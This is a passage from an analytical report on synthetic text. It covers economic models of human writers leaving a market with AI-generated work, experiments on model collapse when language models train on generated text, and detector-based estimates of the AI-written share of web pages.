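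A simple buying rule gives h(λ) a more realistic shape. Suppose a buyer is offered a work at the pooled price p̄ and can refuse it if a perfect check shows that it is synthetic. The check saves the buyer p̄ − q_L = λΔq when the work is synthetic, which happens with probability 1 − λ, so the expected gain per check is λ(1 − λ)Δq.

In the example, the gain from a check is 2 when half the pool is human, compared with 8 under the simple test. If a check costs 1, it is worth buying only while the human share is between about 15% and 85%. When synthetic text first enters a mostly human pool, the gain from checking rises, which slows displacement in a way the simple test leaves out. Once the human share drops below half, the gain falls. With forty synthetic works, it starts at 1.28 and ends at 0.36, so buyers who began by checking would eventually stop, even if the check still worked just as well.

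### Who leaves, and what leaving means

In the ten-writer example, all human work is equally good and the writers with the highest costs leave first, whereas in Akerlof's market the best goods leave first. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, predict nearly the reverse of Akerlof's result. In their model, consumers can see quality. AI produces work cheaply up to a quality ceiling, while a person's costs rise with the square of the quality they aim for. The least skilled creators leave, those in the middle switch to AI, and the most skilled continue without it. A gap opens just above the AI ceiling, because the gain from slightly exceeding AI's quality is smaller than the cost of the extra human effort.

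It follows from the theory that the fate of the best writers depends on whether buyers can recognise them. Zhang and Zhang also simulate a market with 50 human creators, but they tuned it so that only some would survive. The simulation may help explain how the market adjusts, but the survival of human work in it is an assumption.

Luo and colleagues distinguish a creator losing customers from a creator leaving, which the other models treat as the same event. Their platform sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside an AI trained on both. Each creator incurs a cost to stay on the platform, and a creator who leaves takes their training data with them.

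If the platform pays nothing for data, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that the creator doesn't leave. If it must share its AI revenue, that income can cover the creator's costs. The platform then raises the price of human work, customers move to the AI, and the weaker creator sells nothing but stays as a supplier of data. The quality and price of the AI output are the same in both cases, but revenue sharing leaves creators better off and consumers worse off.

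This result complicates the idea that paying for provenance would keep human writing in circulation, because payment might keep it in the corpus while readers see less of it. But the result depends on the platform badly needing both creators. A company that trains on billions of pages would lose very little if one food writer left, and has no reason to protect that writer's sales.

### When people produce less new information

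Writers in Cao's model leave because buyers pay them an average price. The Rutgers economist Zhifeng Cai raises a related concern in *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), using a model with no market for data. Businesses in the model choose between human labour and AI, and later AI learns from records of what those businesses do.

Each business tries to match a target that changes over time, such as what customers want this year. A person relies on public information and a fresh observation of their own. The AI also has public information and its own observation, plus the entire historical record. The record usually makes the AI's guess more accurate, but less useful to anyone who already has the record. For example, a machine that averages a hundred old reviews may judge a restaurant better than a critic who eats there, but the critic adds a new fact to the existing reviews and the machine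 adds almost nothing.

Cai measures information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let γ_L be the precision of the person's own observation, γ_A that of the AI's, γ_S that of public information and γ_t that of the historical record. The best guess gives new observations these weights:

- human: γ_L ÷ (γ_S + γ_L)
- AI: γ_A ÷ (γ_S + γ_A + γ_t)

The square of the weight determines how much new information reaches the data. Greater use of AI lowers the quality of future data if and only if

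γ_A / γ_L < (γ_S + γ_t) / γ_S.

If people and AI make equally good observations, the left side is 1 and the right side is greater than 1 whenever the record is at all useful. In that case, AI still harms future data.

Cai then simulates a sudden fall in the cost of AI. Adoption rises to nearly 100%, the quality of data declines, AI becomes less useful, and adoption settles at 70 to 75%. When AI observations are excellent, however, more machine data makes the AI better. Cai compares this case to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned entirely by playing itself.

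In the simulation, the AI's observations are only 8% as precise as a person's. Cai derives this figure from an experiment with image generators, in which each generation learned only from the previous one's pictures and a standard measure of error rose by about 300%. The experiment is weak evidence about text, or about corpora that keep their human material. Cai also sets γ_S to zero, which makes the right side of the inequality infinite, so AI can't improve the data however good it is. Cai reports that other values give much the same result once the model is refitted to the experiment, but concedes that the 8% may be too low for scientific discovery and may be rising as models get better at reasoning.

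In Cai's model, every record adds information, including those generated by AI, even though Cai writes of "data corruption". The AI receives human and machine records separately, as if each were perfectly labelled. Quality declines because people produce less. In this report's terms, all the harm comes from exit rather than from dilution alone, so better labels would not solve the problem.

Cai instead proposes a tax on AI use if many firms compete to supply it. A monopolist already charges so much that the best policy is a subsidy, starting at about 11% and falling to about 3%. Cai leaves out a market where people could sell their data, arguing that Akerlof's problem would probably ruin it. The model therefore can't show whether a reliable certificate of human origin would bring writers back.

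Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, finds that it probably won't. In this model, people contribute to a shared resource because they want it to exist. Once an AI trained on their contributions can supply similar ones, they have more reason to make contributions that take greater effort, and overall quality rises. Gans's result differs from Cao's largely because Gans models contributors who resemble volunteers on a question-and-answer site, while Cao models writers who need the money.

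### If synthetic text is just as good

All this assumes that losing human writers is bad, but their departure may be efficient if synthetic text has become as good as human text. Suppose a reader needs one set of instructions for descaling a kettle, and a model can produce a perfect set for free. A writer who spends 7 on an equally good one has wasted 7.

Cao accepts this for goods that people only consume, such as handwoven cloth. Machines displaced most hand weavers, some survived by selling to a luxury market, and the quality of the cloth did not suffer. Unlike factory cloth, which plays no part in the design of the next loom, text becomes material for later models and research, and neither the reader nor the producer of the cheap version bears the losses there. A buyer deciding whether to check considers only the private benefit, which may be much smaller than the benefit to everyone.

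Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, offer some support for this reply. In their model, accurate personal advice from AI can weaken people's incentive to learn. If people respond strongly enough and the advice passes a certain level of accuracy, society's shared general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice stays good. A loss can therefore come later even when quality is equal for today's reader.

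However, the reply justifies the writer's 7 only if the human instructions are worth at least 7 to later readers and models. Another page about kettles is almost certainly worth less, but a report from a town that no other journalist has visited could easily be worth that much. The case for protecting human text is strongest where it adds something the existing record lacks, as Cai's model also implies. Training experiments are needed to measure how much later models lose without it.

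The models differ enough for observations to tell some of them apart:

| Model | Price or reward for human work | Withholding | Exit | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gresham's law | Same as for synthetic work | Yes, if it has a better use elsewhere | Not covered | Falls in open circulation |
| Akerlof | One price, falling with average quality | Yes, best goods first | Not covered in the numerical case | Falls, and the market may vanish |
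| Cao, without checking | Pooled average, falling as writers leave | Not covered | Yes, highest costs first | Falls, but not always to zero |
| Zhang and Zhang | Higher for visibly better work | Not covered | Least skilled leave, middle adopts AI | Survives at the top |
| Cai | No market for data | Not covered | Yes, then partly reversed | Near zero, then 25–30% of production |
| Luo and colleagues, with payment for data | Price of human work rises | No | No, but the weaker creator loses all sales | Falls in sales, holds in training data |

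## Training experiments with synthetic text

Text has no silver content to measure, as a coin does, so researchers test whether synthetic text is poor training data by training a language model on it and measuring how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Many of the experiments repeat the cycle, training each new model on text that the previous one wrote.

### Wikipedia after nine generations

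In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known of these experiments. They took OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. In the first version of the experiment, each generation's data replaced the last, so only the first model was trained on the original articles.

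Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely next tokens. Later generations did worse, and Shumailov and colleagues put the loss at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined the curves in an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper. They describe perplexity rising, then falling, then levelling off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's.

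Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled paragraph about Revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits.

In the second version, the training data for every generation included a random 10% of the original data, and the models got only slightly worse. People usually take this as evidence that a little human text helps a lot, and it probably is, but these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

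Two features of the set-up limited the damage. Every generation started from a model that had already learned from the real articles, and the prompts were real text, so some influence of the original always remained. A third feature made the damage worse. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual wording before the next model can learn it.

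### How variety disappears

The mechanism is easier to see without any language. Suppose a program draws 100 heights from a bell curve (a Gaussian), estimates the curve's mean and variance from them, draws 100 new heights from the estimated curve, and repeats. The maximum-likelihood estimate picks the curve under which the sample would have been most probable. Its variance comes out slightly low, because it measures spread around the sample's own mean. With 100 heights, the expected estimate is 99% of the true variance. The next round keeps 99% of that, and after 100 rounds the expected variance is

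0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37% of what it was at the start. Very tall and very short people have become much rarer in the data, although nobody removed them. Most runs end up worse than this average, with half of them below about 13%.

A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, makes each variance estimate right on average. The average variance over many runs then stays at 100% of the original, but only because a few runs drift to very large variances. The median run still falls to about 36%. Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for this corrected estimate. If the rounds continue forever, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit.

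The same arithmetic applies to rare content. If a certain kind of sentence makes up 1% of a corpus, a sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of containing none. The next model then has no examples to learn from, and that kind of sentence doesn't come back. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of this rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data.

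Large samples greatly slow this process. With a million heights per round, the expected variance would take about a million rounds to fall to 37% of its starting value, so sampling error alone can't do much harm to a large corpus in nine generations. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error: a model too simple for its data, such as one bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and imperfections in the training procedure. The choice of beam search probably matters too.

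### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing training data with accumulating it, because the web isn't deleted after a model is trained on it. Their corpus was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. In each generation they trained a new model from scratch and had it write another corpus of the same size. The next model learned only from the newest corpus under replacement, and from the original and every synthetic corpus so far under accumulation.

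The results below are cross-entropy losses, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better:

| Model and parameters | First model | Fourth model, accumulation | Fourth model, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacement had raised the GPT-2 model's loss to 2.91 by the tenth generation, and its perplexity from about 6 to about 18. Under accumulation, the models improved slightly.

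Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might alone explain its better results. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a fourth GPT-2 model on a purely synthetic corpus as large as the accumulated one. Its loss was 2.18, better than under ordinary replacement but much worse than the 1.74 under accumulation.

They also varied the temperature. Lower temperatures make a model favour the likeliest tokens more strongly. Under replacement, the loss reached 9.85 by the tenth generation at a temperature of 0.3, compared with 2.91 at the normal setting of 1.0. This supports the suspicion, raised by beam search, that much of the harm in these experiments depends on how the model generates its text. With accumulation, the low temperature made almost no difference by the fourth generation.

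GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment is itself synthetic. The experiment is a fair test of the feedback loop because it measures whether models drift away from an original corpus, but it can't show whether human text would have been better to begin with. The corpus is also tiny compared with that of Llama 3, a 2024 Meta model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 32,000 times as many.

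For linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues could prove the result. The first model fits a linear rule to noisy data. It then produces new data from the fitted rule, with fresh noise, and the next model fits a rule to that. If σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of inputs and T the number of data points added in each generation, the first model's error is

E₁ = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1).

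Under replacement, earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had shown that the error after n generations is n × E₁. Under accumulation it is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E₁. The squares arise because the data from generation i makes up a fraction 1/i of the corpus when it arrives. Its noise shifts the fitted rule by that fraction, and the error depends on the square of the shift.

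| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

(Errors are multiples of the first model's error.)

Accumulation prevents runaway error, but the synthetic data still does harm here. The tenth model has ten times as much data as the first and a 55% larger error. With ten batches of real data, its error would have been less than a tenth of the first model's. In image generators trained on accumulated pictures of faces, the error also kept rising slowly, and glasses and accessories stopped appearing in new pictures.

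### Can 1% do damage?

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) are much more pessimistic. They study a single round of training on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data as the total amount of data grows. They write that even 1% synthetic data can lead to collapse, meaning that "larger and larger training sets do not enhance performance".

Suppose that y rises by 2 for every unit of x in the real data, and by 2.5 in the synthetic data. A regression fitted to both without distinguishing them estimates a weighted average of the two slopes. If 1% of the data is synthetic, that average is 2.005. Adding more data in the same proportions reduces the noise in the estimate, but the bias of 0.005 remains even with a billion data points.

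In the simplest case, the error that remains is

p² × Δ,

where p is the synthetic share and Δ the error of a model trained on synthetic data alone. At a share of 50% the floor is a quarter of Δ, at 10% it is a hundredth, and at 1% it is one ten-thousandth. The 1% in the paper's abstract is therefore correct and rather alarming to read, since a floor that low would matter only to someone who had already driven every other error lower still.

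Weighting the two kinds of data carefully doesn't remove the floor unless it drives the synthetic share towards zero. Bigger models can make the problem worse when the synthetic data is poor, although the theory predicts this reverses once a model is large enough relative to its data. Dohmatob and colleagues also ran experiments with GPT-2, using children's stories written by Mixtral, another language model.

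Their definition of synthetic data is very broad, covering any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. A person's account of a cricket match would count as synthetic if the test data were about tax law. The theorem is about mixing in data that follows a different rule, so it applies to synthetic text only to the extent that the text describes the world inaccurately.

### Why the results disagree

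Gerstgrasser's and Dohmatob's results can both hold for the same model, because one puts an upper bound on the error and the other a lower bound. Much of the disagreement is about the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some include any increase in average error, while others require the error to grow without limit. Others concern a loss of variety, in which variance shrinks, rare content disappears, or distinct groups in the data blur together. One definition covers the appearance of things that were never in the original data, such as the blue-tailed jackrabbits.

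Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same chart. Alemohammad and colleagues had trained an image generator on a mixture of real and accumulating synthetic faces. A standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called the increase collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the plateau that the model had avoided collapse.

Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the Shumailov paper, told Communications of the ACM that collapse isn't a danger when a model uses synthetic data only once. Gal uses "collapse" to mean errors that compound from one generation to the next, so his claim doesn't conflict with Dohmatob's floor, which appears in the first round.

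The experiments also differ in what they carry over from one generation to the next:

- **Old data.** Replacement discards it and accumulation keeps all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues think the most realistic case may lie between them, with a growing pool of data from which each model sees only a sample. The test error then appears to stabilise, though nobody had proved this when they wrote. *Collapse or Thrive* compares three ways of using the data, in two statistical problems and in the fine-tuning of a language model, and supports the view that good management can contain collapse.
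- **The amount of new data.** Replacement need not be fatal if each synthetic dataset is much larger than the one before. In an example in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) with a slightly biased estimate, the dataset has to grow faster than the square of the generation number. Slower growth isn't enough.
- **The model itself.** *SIGMA* (2026) separates experiments that restart from the same base model in every round from those in which each model inherits its predecessor's parameters, and says inheritance matches real practice. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree. As far as they knew in early 2025, no leading AI company had trained a major model that way.

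Schaeffer and colleagues weighted the papers by how well they match actual practice, and concluded that average error is unlikely to explode. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but say it is unclear how much or how fast. Two of the four, Schaeffer and Koyejo, had also worked on the accumulation paper, so this is not a neutral assessment. Their argument that replacement is a poor model of the web is still strong. Their argument that collapse would be slow is weaker. By their formula, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse, but the formula includes only sampling error, and the low-temperature runs got much worse in ten generations.

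*Position* (2026), a separate paper on communities with little text online, argues that the loss of rare content would hurt these communities most, even if most users notice nothing. A language with few human-written pages has fewer examples of everything, so more of its content is rare enough to disappear.

### How much real data is enough?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) showed that a single real data point in each round of retraining can be enough to prevent collapse. Foffano reports, in a news item of the same title from Marsili's institute, that the work later appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. In June 2026, Caswell wrote in the Tom's Guide article *The internet is full of AI slop* that tiny amounts of human data might keep AI from degrading itself.

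Jangjoo and colleagues study exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that can be fully described by a limited set of numbers. In each round, they fit the model to M samples from the previous round's model and m samples from the real source. With maximum likelihood, the model collapses when m = 0, but one real sample per round (m = 1) can prevent collapse indefinitely, even if M is enormous.

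The heights example shows why one point can matter so much. With 100 heights, sampling removes about 1% of the variance in each round, while including one real height moves the estimate about 1% of the way back towards the true value. The two effects remain similar in size with one real height among a million, because both shrink at the same rate. If every round uses 99 synthetic heights and one fresh real one, the expected variance settles at about 66% of the true value. With 90 synthetic and ten real heights, it settles at about 95%.

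This result is much weaker than it sounds. Jangjoo and colleagues give a formula for the range of models the process eventually produces. It implies that m real points per round leave the model about as uncertain as an estimate from 2m real observations, however much synthetic data it has processed. With one real point per round, a model of human height never collapses, but it is about as uncertain as an estimate made by measuring two people.

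The paper warns that large neural networks have far more parameters than its theory assumes. Even within the theory, the remedy depends on the model. Regularisation, a common technique that discourages extreme parameter values, can sometimes prevent collapse without real data. In the paper's example with a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events, regularisation failed and only outside data helped.

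Other work from 2026 doesn't establish what share of real data is enough to prevent collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) fits a Gaussian to a mixture of real and synthetic samples without marking which are real. Collapse is avoided when the real share is fixed at any level above zero, and even when it slowly shrinks to zero, but the estimate of the mean improves more slowly as the share approaches zero. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), which is about language models, cites evidence that small fixed shares of human data are not enough, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) repeats the warning that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

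### Synthetic text made on purpose

Developers who generate their own training text can control its style, variety and source material. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's software for generating such text, cites work on textbook-style text, on using personas to add variety, and on rephrasing web pages. A rephrased page is mixed text, so its facts can come from the original page, whereas the facts in a model's continuation of its own earlier output come from the model.

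Yunzhen Feng, one of the *Strong Model Collapse* researchers, told *Communications of the ACM* about experiments in which a language model scores its own output and only the highest-scoring output is kept. Scores from several models, or from people, improve the selection. Without careful selection, Feng said, mixing in synthetic data can require much more data and computing to reach the same performance.

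Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, work out when selecting training data helps. In their theory, a generator labels examples, sometimes wrongly, an imperfect judge selects which ones to keep, and a simple classifier learns from those. They tried strong and weak generators with small and large amounts of data. Keeping everything was best in three of the four combinations. The exception was a strong generator with plenty of data, where it was better to keep a small set of hard examples. If some data must be discarded and the generator is weak but the judge is excellent, it is best to keep the easy examples.

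They use this theory to explain some puzzling results on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, solved 16.5% of the problems before extra training. It solved 50.2% after training on 114,000 worked solutions, 53.3% after training on 59,000 selected ones, and 56.7% after training on just 1,000 chosen from those 59,000. On the hardest problems, however, the score rose with more examples, from 28.4% with 1,000 to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. In the theory's terms, the model was already a strong generator for most AIME problems and a weak one for the hardest. The explanation fits, but the datasets came from different projects, so they differed in more than size.

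The judge in this theory evaluates whether an example is correct and how hard it is, regardless of who wrote it. That can work very well in mathematics, because a program can check an answer from any source. Provenance is most valuable where quality is hardest to test directly. If the only account of a council meeting comes from one reporter, for example, a buyer can't verify it from the text alone and needs to know where it came from.

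### What is a human token worth?

With coins, the exchange rate followed from the silver: one good shilling for 3.7 bad ones in the earlier example. Something similar is possible for text. Train a model on H human tokens and S synthetic ones, and record its loss on human text it has not seen. Then find H′, the number of human tokens that would have given the same loss on their own. The synthetic tokens did the work of H′ − H human ones, so one human token was worth

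S ÷ (H′ − H)

synthetic tokens. Finding H′ takes a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's loss to the amount of data. Kang and colleagues (2025) take this approach to synthetic text, including rephrased web pages, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*.

The TinyStories results allow a rough estimate of how many synthetic tokens match one human token, with the original stories standing in for human text. A GPT-2 model trained on a fifth of the stories, 94 million tokens, had a loss of 2.56. Accumulating three synthetic sets of the same size, 282 million tokens in all, lowered the loss to 2.28. A model trained on all 470 million original tokens reached 1.82. If the loss falls along a smooth curve between the two original corpus sizes, 160 to 175 million original tokens would have given 2.28. The synthetic tokens therefore lowered the loss as much as about 70 to 80 million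 more original tokens would have, or roughly one original token for every four synthetic ones.

That rate changes even within this one experiment, because the value of a synthetic token depends on what else the builder could have done and on the model that wrote it. Three passes over the same 94 million original tokens, with no synthetic text, gave a loss of 1.99, so someone who already had the original stories would have done better to repeat them than to add the synthetic ones. When the models in each generation trained for three passes, the synthetic sets came from better models, and adding those sets lowered the loss further, to 1.87.

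On other tasks the rate doesn't exist. In Gerstgrasser's regression, adding synthetic data raises the error above that of the original data alone, so its value is negative. In Dohmatob's, the error of a mixture with a fixed synthetic share can't fall below a floor, so no amount of extra data at that share will match a large enough supply of real data. The rate also depends on which test is used. For AIME as a whole, the best result came from 1,000 worked solutions, while for the hardest problems it came from a million.

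Average loss also depends mostly on common text, since that is most of what the model has to predict. Synthetic tokens can look worthwhile by that measure even as the model gets worse at a minority language or an obscure trade.

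## Measurements of synthetic text on the web and in corpora

Researchers set the share of synthetic text in training experiments, but they have to estimate it on the web. They do this with detectors, which are classifiers that predict from the text alone whether a model wrote it. Their headline estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to 50%, even though most of the teams sampled the same archive and used a detector from the same company, Pangram.

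### One page in ten

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2021 to July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. They scored each page with Open Pangram, a free detector whose scores run from 0 for fully human text to 1 for fully synthetic text. They counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the count includes mixed text. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs of AI authorship.

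Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%. The 10% covers everything a crawler could find that month, including old pages, and is roughly the share a corpus builder would get by taking the English part of the crawl unfiltered. The 35% better reflects what people are adding to the web now, because it leaves out pages that predate ChatGPT and so lower the overall share.

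The 35% figure is much less reliable. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the figure is based on 1,500 pages at most, and Pew warns that dated pages are not a random subset. If detectors mistakenly flag 1% of older pages and flag 35% of newer ones, an overall rate of 10% implies that only about 26% of pages are newer than ChatGPT. If half of all pages are newer, the rate among them would have to be about 19%. Blogs and news sites probably date their pages more often than local business sites do, and their use of chatbots may differ.

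Bestvater and colleagues also counted stylistic habits common in chatbot prose, which doesn't require a detector. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026. Sentences like "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Human writers may have picked up these habits themselves, but the trend is at least consistent with the detector results.

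### What people publish now

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, solved the problem of missing dates by using the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. They drew 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025 and took the oldest copy of each page. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on the page's longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

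Pew treats Dolezal's figure as broadly in line with its own 35%, but the match is partly a coincidence. Dolezal's figure is for pages new in mid-2025, while Pew's covers pages published from December 2022 to July 2026, including the early months when few people used chatbots. If both figures are right, either the share among the newest pages is well above 35% or Pew's dated sample has few pages from those early months.

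Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about how synthetic text affects the web. For each, they measured a property of every month's pages and checked whether it correlated with that month's AI share.

| Fear | What they measured | Correlation with AI share | Held up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
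| False statements become more common | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | No |
| Pages stop linking to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Text gets longer and emptier | How far a page can be compressed | −0.02 | No |
| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | No |

The first result matters most for training, because the experiments also found a loss of variety. Pages flagged as AI had an average similarity of 0.070, a third higher than the 0.053 for other pages, though both are close to zero on a scale where identical texts score 1. It isn't clear that the models caused the difference, because people may use chatbots more for some subjects than for others, and marketing pages, for example, look alike whoever wrote them.

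The four failures are weak evidence that nothing happened. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the tests could easily miss a moderate effect. The two successes may be spurious, since anything else that changed steadily over those years would also correlate with the AI share.

The highest figures come from the marketing agency Graphite. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), Graphite ran three detectors on each of 55,400 dated English articles and listicles from Common Crawl and averaged the results. Mostly AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new ones within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share then leveled off, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last quarter of that year, and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

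Graphite has marked an earlier version, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, as superseded. It relied on a single detector with a false positive rate of 4.2%, and its estimates were on average 3.3 percentage points higher than those in the newer study. In the newer study, all three detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. On average, they also missed less than 2% of test articles generated by GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, but Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had reworked.

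Graphite attributes the plateau to synthetic articles doing badly in search. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports a companion study in which people had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search. Graphite sells advice on search traffic, so it has an interest in the matter. But He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, found a similar pattern by counting whole sites. Mostly machine-written sites made up 20.9% of those that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, but 13.6% of those linked from Bing's results in 2025. Some of that gap may come from a year's growth in the number of such sites.

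All of this is far below the 90% that, according to Axios, a 2022 Europol report expected by 2026.

### Correcting for detector error

A detector flags some human pages and misses some synthetic ones, so the share it flags is not the true share. Let π be the true share, s the detector's sensitivity (the proportion of synthetic pages it catches) and f its false positive rate. Then

observed share = π × s + (1 − π) × f,

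and solving for π gives

π = (observed share − f) ÷ (s − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen adjustment. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies it to research papers posted on the preprint server arXiv.

Pew's .com pages make a good example. Open Pangram flagged about 1.1% of them in 2021 and 2022, when hardly any can have been synthetic, so f is about 1.1%. In 2026 it flagged 9.35%. If its sensitivity is 95%, the true share is

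(9.35 − 1.1) ÷ (95 − 1.1) ≈ 8.8%.

That 95% is an assumption, and it is probably too high. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested Open Pangram on fully synthetic English text from outside its training data and found a sensitivity of about 72.5%. With that figure, the true share comes to 11.6%, which is above the observed share because the detector misses more synthetic pages than it wrongly flags human ones.

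The same sum works for the other domains in Bestvater and colleagues' data, using each domain's own flags from 2021 and 2022 as its false positive rate:

| Domain | Flagged, 2021–22 | Flagged, 2026 | Corrected, 95% sensitivity | Corrected, 72.5% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.35% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.59% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.03% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| .gov | 0.3% | 0.76% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

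False positives account for about a tenth of the flagged pages on .com, too few to matter much, but about half on .edu. Applying the .com false-positive rate to .edu would produce a negative share of synthetic text. The .gov row is also weak evidence, since 0.76% of 669 pages is five pages.

The correction applies only to totals, so the verdict on a single page can still be wrong. Pew also ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the first detector on 96% of them. Agreement would be high even by chance, because both detectors leave the great majority of pages unflagged. Pew also reports a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.61. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, that kappa means they agreed on slightly under half of the pages that either one flagged. Their totals were still close because the disagreements largely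 cancelled out.

The correction assumes that detectors misclassify today's human writing about as often as human writing from 2022, which cannot be checked against old pages. If people now write a little more like the chatbots they use every day, the false positive rate has risen, and some of the measured growth in synthetic text is a change in human style.

### A higher estimate from the same archive

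Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. Their model estimates the synthetic share and the detectors' error rates together, and lets the error rates differ by language, page length and type of site. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The estimate is 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages without any English. By domain, it is 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, and about 6% for both .edu and .gov.

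Two studies of English pages, a month apart, used the same archive and the same detector but arrived at 10% and 32.8%. Synthetic pages that the detector missed explain only part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues also excluded every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the archive. If English pages are too short about as often as others, and the short ones contain no synthetic text, then 58 of every 100 English pages would be long enough to count, and 19 of those would be synthetic or mixed. A detector with 72.5% sensitivity would catch about 14 of the 19 and, with about one false positive, would flag about 15 pages, compared with Pew's 10. If Pew's sample also included pages that combine English with another language, where the estimated share is lower, the expected number drops to about 12.

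The rest may be due to different settings. Visokay and colleagues chose a more sensitive threshold, at which Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, against roughly 1% in Pew's samples. They also removed menus and other clutter before scoring, whereas Pew's text files probably still contained some.

The higher estimate depends heavily on its correction. On old pages that mixed English with another language, Open Pangram's false positive rate was 28.5%, more than the model's final estimate of the share of synthetic text on such pages. Visokay and colleagues checked that these flags were mistakes by using Pangram's newer commercial detector, which flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and none of the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. The higher estimate is probably closer to the truth for a corpus builder, because filters tend to remove very short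 pages anyway.

The machine-written share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This growth complicates the claim in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) that Graphite's flat line was a sign that machine writing had, for now, reached a limit.

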